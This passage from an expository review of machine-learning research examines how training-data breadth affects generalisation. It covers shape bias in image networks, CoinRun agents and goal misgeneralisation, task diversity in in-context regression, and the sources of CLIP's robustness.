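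A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, chose shape over texture 34% of the time. With the developmental diet, this rose to between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. The 70% version was also slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than the network trained without the diet (65.0% against 63.0%), while a version that reached 83% was about four points less accurate. In tests on a smaller collection, networks chose shape 73% of the time with contrast development alone, 41% with blur alone, and 85% with all three changes together. Each comparison used a single trained network per condition.

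The diet adds no new objects, scenes or viewpoints, and it withholds detail for much of training. It includes a wider range of image quality than ordinary training, but that range cannot fully explain the network's reliance on shape. When Lu and colleagues presented the same levels of blur, contrast and colour in random order, the network relied on shape less than when the levels followed the order of human development. Features learned early seem to persist after the fine detail returns, so the order of the data matters as well as their breadth.

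Lu and colleagues also found that a network can score high on the cue-conflict pictures and still be poor at recognising shapes. They tested networks on scenes whose elements together form the outline of an unrelated object. A network trained on stylized pictures, which does well on cue conflict, identified the hidden shape only 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 36.2% for the most shape-based network with the developmental diet. Lu and colleagues did not retrain their networks on a new task with a better cue than shape, as Malhotra and colleagues had done, so it is unclear whether their networks' preference for shape would last any longer than the one from Stylized-ImageNet.

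The networks in all these experiments learned from still pictures. People also see objects move and turn, and they walk around objects and pick them up. This may teach them that an object's shape stays the same while its appearance changes. Veerabadran and colleagues list richer experience, a wider range of goals and explicit knowledge of three-dimensional structure among the possible reasons why adversarial patterns affect people so little. They did not test these explanations, but they cite other studies in which networks became more robust with more data or with several training tasks. Lu and colleagues propose future work on bodily action and video from a child's point of view.

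## Experiments that vary the number of game levels or tasks

The image experiments mostly kept one collection of pictures and changed the cues in it. Researchers can control breadth more directly when a program generates the training data, because they can choose how many different situations it produces. They have done this with video game levels and small mathematical problems.

### What a CoinRun agent responds to

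CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and collects a coin at the right end. A program generates the layout of each level at random. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network to play the game by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The only reward was for reaching the coin.

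The network receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. It outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate, called the value function, of how likely the agent is to complete the level, with a small discount for time.

Hilton and colleagues used the value function to find out what the network responds to. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the activity in one hidden layer, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the value estimate. The contribution of each unit in the layer is then

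$$\mathbf{a}\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F(t\,\mathbf{a})\,dt,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In words, the method raises the layer's activity from zero to its actual level and adds up how much each unit changes the estimate along the way. The contributions sum to $F(\mathbf{a})-F(\mathbf{0})$, so they account for the whole difference from a silent layer.

The researchers then grouped units whose contributions tended to occur together, which gave eight features. To see what a feature responded to, they looked at the parts of game pictures that activated it most. Some features clearly matched objects, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left.

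The researchers checked two of these interpretations by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the feature for enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. When the researchers instead made buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must still have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

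### From 100 levels to 100,000

Hilton and colleagues next trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two of the researchers separately judged how interpretable each agent's eight features were. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value estimate made sense (a background object, for example, should have no effect). The table gives averages over the two agents, with the range of the four ratings (two agents, two raters) in the last column.

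| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so success in training gave no hint of these differences.

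The overall rise in interpretable features is much larger than the disagreement between the raters, but the figures for agents trained on few levels are unreliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The share of interpretable features stayed low between 100 and 1,000 levels, even though success on unseen levels improved by about 11 percentage points.

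The agent trained on 100 levels seems to have memorised them. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it moved through a level, which suggests that it had learned how many steps remained until the end. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects, probably because these showed which level the agent was in and how far it had got. The objects were useful for this only because the agent saw the same backgrounds repeatedly.

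Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found similar overfitting in a more extreme test. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in a set of games including CoinRun. In most games the agents became good at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

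### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain their results. It states that a network will usually develop features that people can interpret at a given level of abstraction (such as colours, objects or rules) if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level. This is narrower than the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns whether different learners converge on the same summaries of the world.

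They argue for the "only if" part on the grounds that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and an agent that can succeed by memorising its levels does not need general features. They do not expect the "if" part to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. Varying the colour of the sky, for instance, would not by itself make a network represent clouds. They still expect the "if" part to hold often, because a lack of diversity is usually what prevents a model from generalising.

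The phrase "at a given level of abstraction" matters because CoinRun's level generator randomises only the layout of walls, enemies and other objects. The interpretable features were mostly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which detects objects and their positions. The game has only a handful of lower-level visual patterns, and the early layers seem to have memorised particular arrangements of colour. The game's higher-level rules are few, simple and fixed, and the later layers mixed objects in combinations that the researchers found hard to decipher.

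They also tried to make the game more visually diverse by using randomly generated images for its objects and adding noise. They hoped this would improve feature visualization, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. For networks trained on photographs, the result is often recognisable. For CoinRun it was a featureless cloud of colour, and the added diversity made no noticeable difference.

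Hilton and colleagues suspect that the agent could still identify each object by a few pixels, since CoinRun does not require much visual ability. If so, diversity affects features only where it makes the existing shortcut fail, and the number of different pictures is a poor measure of diversity. The researchers similarly concluded that diversity may need to be judged against what the task requires.

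They called their results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They acknowledged that the ratings were subjective, and that the raters could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because a smooth value estimate was a sign of memorisation. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it.

Later studies provide only indirect evidence on the hypothesis. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) trained agents on four games with random layouts, including CoinRun, and sorted the agents' internal states into clusters. Fifteen people watched clips from three of the games, grouped by cluster, and rated how interpretable the groups were. Average ratings were above 4 out of 5 for seven of the nine combinations of game and question. This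 fits the "if" direction of the hypothesis, but the researchers trained the clustering module together with the agent, which may have made the clusters clearer. They also did not compare agents trained on few levels with agents trained on many.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun rather than to play the game. The networks had low error on ordinary test data, but they did not adequately represent the relevant features and badly mispredicted the reward out of distribution. This doesn't refute the diversity hypothesis, because predicting rewards may require less than playing does. It shows that good performance on new data from the same source can occur without the features a person would expect, though the two mostly rose together in Hilton and colleagues' experiment.

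### A coin that is always at the end

Even with 100,000 levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this causes a problem for their method. If coins and long walls always appear together, the network could raise its value estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with the same total effect.

The agent's actions are ambiguous in the same way, since "go to the coin" and "go to the right" bring the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested which goal an agent had learned. They trained it on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They also tested the network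 that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored moved coins too, though the test used a slightly different version of the game.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. They point out that this requires some breadth in the training data. An agent trained on very few levels tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails on new levels. Training on many levels teaches it to run and jump well in any of them, so it can reliably reach the wrong place.

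The agent's success rate with moved coins can be misleading, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

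Two further tests showed that the agent's value function had learned to respond to the wall at the end of a level, while its policy had learned to move right, although both had been trained with the same coin. Across 950 images from the game, the value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

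Whether a feature is interpretable and whether it is a shortcut are separate questions, though the diversity hypothesis can make them look like one. Randomising the layouts helped produce features that a person could recognise, but "the wall at the end" is as easy to understand as "the coin", even if it is a shortcut. A coin detector in the network also does not show that the agent is trying to reach coins.

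### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past a moved coin in the test, and larger shares reduced it further.

It is surprising that so few levels were enough, because they barely changed the reward for running right. Judging by the replication's baseline, an agent that always runs right would still hit more than half of the moved coins, so it would miss the coin in only about 1% of its training levels. But the coin brings the reward wherever it is, so an agent that learns to follow it loses nothing on the other levels. As in the tasks where the core feature is always right, a few counterexamples can have a large effect if training continues for long enough. With the 100,000 levels that Langosco and colleagues normally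 used, 2% is about 2,000 levels, which did more to correct the agent's goal than the other 98,000 could.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to generalise to coins anywhere. Every training coin was still near the end, but "run to the end" was no longer a good rule.

Training had to vary more in a maze game than in CoinRun before the agent stopped relying on location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. As the region grew, the agent did better in mazes with cheese anywhere, but it still relied on location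 until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner first is only a small detour if the cheese is always nearby, whereas an agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun may lose the whole reward.

Training can also vary the target's position completely while its other properties always occur together. In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so nothing in training distinguished its colour from its shape. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

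Langosco and colleagues found a related failure where the misleading rule was not a perfect predictor. An agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The training mazes varied in layout but always had fewer keys than chests.

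More levels may add little in other games. *Witness* (2026) trained a model on puzzle games with fixed sets of levels and tested it on other levels with the same rules. The model also improved on the unseen levels, and the gap between trained and unseen levels did not grow during training. The paper concluded that varied levels were unnecessary in these games and that training could focus on varied rules. This is compatible with the CoinRun results, because the model could already complete some levels before this training and may already have had general skills. It is another reason to identify which property of the data varies before counting examples.

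### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In a game with many possible shortcuts, researchers must guess which rule an agent has learned and then design a test for it. Some mathematical tasks allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can calculate the answers that a learner that memorises and one that generalises would each give.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. An input $\mathbf{x}$ is another list of eight numbers, and its answer is $y=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, receives a sequence of up to 16 inputs from one task and predicts the answer to each from the input–answer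 pairs before it. It has to work out the task from these examples while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

The researchers drew $T$ tasks at random and trained the network only on those. They generated new inputs and noise for every sequence, so the network never saw the same sequence twice.

A learner can approach this training set in two ways. One is to remember all $T$ tasks and average over them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt:

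$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i},\qquad p_i=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big).$$

This has the lowest possible average error on the training tasks. The other way is ridge regression, which estimates $\mathbf{w}$ from the examples without a list of known tasks:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_{\text{ridge}}=\big(\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I}\big)^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y},$$

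where $\mathbf{X}$ contains the inputs so far and $\mathbf{y}$ their answers. This has the lowest possible average error over all the tasks that the researchers could have drawn.

In a version with one number instead of eight, suppose the only training tasks are $w=1$ and $w=2$, and the prompt contains four examples, each with an input of 1. If all four answers are 2, the memorising estimate is 2.00 and the ridge estimate is 1.88, so memorising helps. If all four answers are 3, which fits neither training task, the memorising estimate is still 2.00, while the ridge estimate is 2.82. More such examples move the ridge estimate closer to 3, but the memorising estimate can never exceed 2.

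### The number of tasks at which the solution changes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error closely matched the memorising estimator's. It did very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more training tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising estimator did, but its training error was higher than it could have achieved by memorising.

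Raventós and colleagues then gave the network more sequences from each task while keeping the number of tasks the same. They found that the effect of the extra data changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, the extra data made the network more like the memorising estimator and, from about 1,000 tasks upwards, less like ridge regression. Above it, the network became more like ridge regression.

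Whether more data of the same kind helped a model generalise thus depended on how many tasks the data already covered. The threshold was the same whether the researchers enlarged the batches or trained for more steps. Too little exposure to each task is also unlikely to explain the result, since even with 32,768 tasks the standard training run contained nearly 4,000 sequences from each one.

The transformer did better on new tasks than the memorising estimator, even when the researchers gave the estimator a blurred version of each remembered task, with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. They were testing whether the transformer was memorising its tasks only roughly, which would blur them together and so happen to help with new ones.

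With enough training tasks, the model could also handle tasks that were not near copies of those it had trained on. Raventós and colleagues tested it on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. A model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the memorising estimator. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than that estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

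The threshold depended on the problem and on the network:

- With tasks of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, it was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks. It therefore doubled each time the size of a task doubled, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially.
- A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making this network deeper or wider raised the threshold, while making the standard one wider had no effect.
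- Weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

A larger network may need more varied data before it stops memorising, at least within a certain range of sizes. Nobody knows how many tasks a language model would need because, as Raventós and colleagues note, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

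*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why a network would learn a general solution even though memorising gives a lower training loss. The explanation adds a penalty for complexity. A memorising solution is more complex because it has to store every task, whereas a general one needs only a procedure. A network biased towards simple solutions will start with the general one and switch to memorising only when the evidence for the better fit outweighs the extra complexity.

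They express this as the log-odds of memorising against generalising after $N$ training steps on $T$ tasks:

$$\eta(N,T)=\gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(T)\;-\;\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on the training tasks, and $K$ is the complexity of each solution. Nobody can compute the ideal measure of complexity, the length of the shortest program that implements the solution, so the researchers compressed the code and data for each solution and used the smallest compressed size. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of trained networks. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two solutions' outputs, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising solution.

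Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network generalises. The loss term grows with $N$ and may eventually make the network memorise. Having more tasks delays this because it raises $K_{\text{mem}}$, since there is more to store, and usually lowers $\Delta L$, since a long enough list of tasks resembles the full range of possible ones.

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch,

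$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(T)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would make the switch come four times as late. Halving $\Delta L$ as well would make it come sixteen times as late. As $\Delta L$ approaches zero, the switch comes so late that in practice the network keeps generalising.

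Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task and a task with balls and urns. In the urn task, the network is given a series of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next ball. The memorising solution infers which training urn the balls are likely to have come from, while the general solution estimates the urn's proportions from the balls drawn so far.

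The formula closely fit the networks' outputs. For linear regression, its predictions explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average. For balls and urns, the rank correlation was 0.97, and for classification, the average agreement was 0.92. The three constants were enough to describe 11 training runs at a time, including conditions left out of the fitting. But the researchers fitted the constants separately for each setting, so the formula can't be used to predict how many training tasks will be enough for a new network in a new setting.

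More impressively, the formula predicted patterns the researchers had not fitted it to. The switch was most abrupt where the two solutions were about equally likely, and the time taken to reach it grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The last two measured switches came later than predicted, which the researchers attribute to the fading effect of their learning-rate schedule. Wider networks memorised more, and the formula captured this with a smaller $\beta$, meaning a lower penalty on complexity. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that enlarging a small network raised its threshold.

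The two teams disagree about what happens when a network trains on many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold the network only moved closer to ridge regression, even when they trained small networks four times as long. They interpret this as a change in how the network learns. Wurgaft and colleagues observed that networks slowly moved towards memorising even with many tasks, as their formula predicts. The two views differ little for training runs of ordinary length, but if Wurgaft and colleagues are right, broad data may only delay memorising in a network with enough capacity.

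Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their settings have only two plausible solutions and that they modelled only the networks' behaviour on the training tasks. They also consider compressed file size a crude measure of how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement.

### Remembered tasks and shortcuts

The regression experiments resemble the part of the CoinRun study that varied the number of levels. The network can store what it needs about each task or level when there are few, but as the number grows, storing them takes more capacity and a general method works better. Training performance would not have revealed poor generalisation in either case, since the agent with 100 levels completed nearly all of them and memorising is the best possible strategy on a fixed list of regression tasks.

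The agent that ran past the coin followed a single rule, "run to the right," which worked in every training level and which it could apply to layouts it had never seen. This problem differs from memorization, because a memorized task is correct information about one situation and fails only because it doesn't apply to others.

Because training favours simple solutions, the effect of more breadth depends on which solution is simpler. In the regression tasks, the general solution is simpler, and each additional task makes memorising more complex. In CoinRun, the shortcut of running to the right is probably simpler than recognising the coin and finding a way to it, and it is just as simple for 100,000 layouts as for 100. More layouts can therefore make an agent stop memorising levels without making it any less likely to run to the right. The shortcut becomes less successful only if some levels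 have the coin somewhere else.

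## Experiments that change the make-up of image and robot datasets

Photographs and robot recordings, unlike generated game levels, come from collections that other people put together, often for other purposes. To study breadth, researchers filter, combine or add to these collections, then train the same kind of model on each version. Image researchers began with a model that did unexpectedly well on unfamiliar pictures and tried to find out why. Robotics researchers instead had to explain why models trained on over a million recordings still failed at simple instructions.

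### Why CLIP was a puzzle

OpenAI's CLIP, the image-text model that came closest to people in the comparison of visual cues, learned from 400 million web pictures and their accompanying text. Its image network and text network are trained to make a picture's representation similar to that of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. It can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's thousand classes without training on ImageNet's labels.

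Researchers use several changed test sets to see how well a classifier copes with unfamiliar pictures of ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, collected by repeating the original procedure.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains black and white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains paintings, patterns and other renditions of 200 of the classes.
- ObjectNet shows real objects against random backgrounds, turned in random directions and photographed from random viewpoints.
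- ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network had misclassified.

Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, even though its pictures look much like the originals. The CLIP models lose only 6 points, and also lose much less than usual on many other test sets that differ from ImageNet. Several years of work on better training methods had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

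CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness:

1. the size of the training set;
2. the training distribution;
3. the use of text instead of class labels in training;
4. the use of text prompts, such as "a photo of a dog", in testing;
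5. the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones.

### Measuring robustness at equal accuracy

A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the changed sets too, so comparing accuracy on the changed sets alone would mix up robustness with general skill. Fang and colleagues therefore used a measure called effective robustness. One first fits a curve $\beta$ to many ordinary ImageNet models, which gives the accuracy to expect on a changed set from a model's accuracy on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is how far it lies above that curve:

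$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

For example, if ordinary models that score 75% on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

This measure rules out the size of the training set as a cause. Earlier studies by Taori and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues had trained models on random subsets of a dataset. Training on less data lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on the changed sets together, so the models stayed on the curve. CLIP's 400 million training pictures therefore help explain its accuracy on ImageNet, but not why it lies above the curve.

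### The same pictures with captions or with labels

To test the effect of text, the researchers needed pictures with both class labels and natural captions. Many ImageNet pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers looked up their original titles, descriptions and tags. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 pictures. The text includes the class name for 94% of them.

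They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and the same kind of image network on the class labels. They also trained networks in both ways on parts of the collection, which makes it possible to compare networks with similar ImageNet accuracy. The last row of the table describes a different experiment, explained below.

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
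|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Captions, captions | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, 60% of the pictures | 41.2% | 33.0% | 16.7% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| YFCC pictures, then labels | 35.7% | 32.4% | 18.8% | 6.0% | 12.7% |

The network trained on captions needed the whole collection to match the ImageNet accuracy that networks trained on labels reached with between 30% and 40% of it. At that accuracy, it did somewhat better than the label-trained networks on ObjectNet, worse on sketches, and about the same or slightly worse on the other two test sets. Captions therefore gave no consistent advantage in robustness.

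CLIP's text network might still have learned something from the 400 million captions that it could not have learned from a small collection. To test this, the researchers replaced the untrained text network with CLIP's own and trained only the image network on ImageNet-Captions. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The final row comes from a test on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr pictures. Training CLIP on this set is known to give some effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a form of contrastive learning. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million pictures, and fine-tuned the network on those. This string matching was the only language processing in the system.

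This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for CLIP trained on the same collection, and had similar effective robustness. The table shows how much changing the pictures mattered. The YFCC network did better on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet than the network trained on 60% of the ImageNet-Captions labels, even though it was less accurate on ImageNet. The two networks had different architectures, but OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture made little difference to CLIP's robustness.

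### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues also ran over a hundred experiments with different test prompts, including some made of random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only because they lowered accuracy.

The label-trained networks show how this can happen. One trained on all the pictures scored 48.7% on ImageNet and 10.8% on sketches. If it guessed at random on half of the test pictures, it would score about 24.4% and 5.4%. Networks trained on less data scored 22.8% and 29.3% on ImageNet, but only 2.2% and 3.6% on sketches. The half-guessing network would therefore seem more robust than an ordinary network of the same accuracy, although guessing had only made it worse. The prompts that raised effective robustness raised it no more than such guessing would.

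The contrastive loss did not cause CLIP's robustness either. Several contrastive methods gave little or no effective robustness to networks trained on ImageNet images. Masked image modelling gave somewhat more, though far less than CLIP has. Fang and colleagues do not settle why, so the training method may have a small effect of its own.

The remaining explanation is the training distribution, which the YFCC experiment supports directly. Fang and colleagues describe the web distribution as more diverse, but they swapped one collection for another and did not vary breadth separately. Since ImageNet and YFCC both draw on Flickr, the difference between them probably has more to do with how the images were selected than with the website they came from. People checked ImageNet's images against the class names, which may have favoured typical examples, while YFCC contains whatever Flickr users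 posted.

### What captions add

If captions do not make a model more robust, they may still affect which features it learns. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, compared CLIP with SimCLR for this purpose because the two methods share nearly the same loss. For a picture with representation $z$ and a match with representation $z_+$, it is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z,z_+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{n}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z,z_n)/\tau\big)},$$

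where "sim" measures similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the match and the mismatched examples. The loss is low when a picture is much more similar to its match than to anything else. In SimCLR the match is an altered copy of the picture, and in CLIP it is the caption. The researchers used the same pictures, image network and image alterations for both methods. They then froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier on its representation for each of 12 other tasks, such as recognising flowers or types of aircraft.

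The first comparison trained models on COCO, a set of about 120,000 pictures with captions in which paid writers described the important parts of each picture. Average accuracy on tasks other than COCO was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when training used a different one of a picture's five captions each time the picture appeared. An ordinary classifier trained on COCO's labels did best on COCO but reached only 47.2% on the other tasks.

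Captions became useful only above about 50,000 pictures for COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions (a collection of web pictures with filtered captions) and 500,000 for YFCC. With 100,000 pictures from YFCC or Conceptual Captions, CLIP did worse than SimCLR. Once there was enough data, SimCLR did not catch up with CLIP even when trained on still more pictures.

The quality of the text explains much of the difference between collections. A COCO caption such as "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard" describes what is visible, while people on Flickr tend to write about things the picture does not show. Santurkar and colleagues estimated that one COCO picture with its caption was as useful as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC. When they used a captioning model to write new descriptions for 100,000 pictures from each of the two web collections, CLIP's disadvantage relative to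 COCO disappeared.

Captions broaden the training task even if the pictures stay the same, because a caption that names several things encourages the network to represent all of them, whereas a class label rewards only features that help identify one object. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with artificial captions made from COCO's object labels. Captions that named every object, always by the same word, gave an average accuracy of 59.2%. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the captions left out some objects, and to 56.6% when they also varied the words.

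These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A network can learn features that are useful to a new classifier and still lose as much accuracy on changed pictures as other networks with the same ImageNet score. But the ImageNet-Captions experiment used fewer than half a million Flickr pictures, and Flickr text seems to help least at that size, so the YFCC experiment, with 14.8 million pictures, is better evidence that text does not directly cause robustness.

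### Common and rare classes

Some classes are also far more frequent than others in web collections. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, examined how strongly a model's accuracy on a class depends on how often the class occurs in training. This differs from the robustness Fang and colleagues measured, because the test pictures do not change. CLIP's accuracy depended less on frequency than that of ordinary classifiers. By the researchers' count, 29 ImageNet classes appear fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, yet a CLIP model trained on that collection recognised at least half of the test pictures for 12 of them.

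More descriptive captions made CLIP less dependent on class frequency, but part of its advantage over an ordinary classifier came from comparing each picture with fewer classes at a time, rather than from language. An ordinary classifier compares each picture with all thousand classes, including the most common ones, while CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch, which covered about 600 classes in one setting. When Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose among a random selection of classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. Selections of about 100 classes worked best.

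Wen and colleagues also made several training sets of equal size, with different amounts of variety within each class, from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures. Models trained on sets with more variety within classes depended less on class frequency. Using web pictures was not enough by itself, because their very unequal class frequencies also made models more biased towards common classes.

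### Training CLIP without drawings

Fang and colleagues' conclusion leaves two explanations for CLIP's success on changed test sets. Training on varied pictures may have taught it features that also work on kinds of pictures it has never seen. Alternatively, the web collection it trained on may have contained pictures like those in the tests. For example, a model can recognise sketches of dogs more easily if it has trained on many captioned sketches.

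Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed pictures from CLIP's training data that closely resembled the test pictures, and CLIP still did well. This suggested that CLIP relied on general features. But training data without close copies of the test sketches can still contain millions of other sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the filtered data consisted of renditions, their term for sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified or flat textures.

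For the new study, the researchers tried to remove this whole kind of picture. They sorted 19,000 LAION pictures by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION. They accepted only the classifiers' confident decisions, which were about 98% correct on labelled pictures held back for checking. From a version of LAION with about 200 million pictures and no duplicates, they obtained 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because several rendition sets contained photographs.

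They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million pictures. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The photograph tests include ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the rendition tests include ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
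| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

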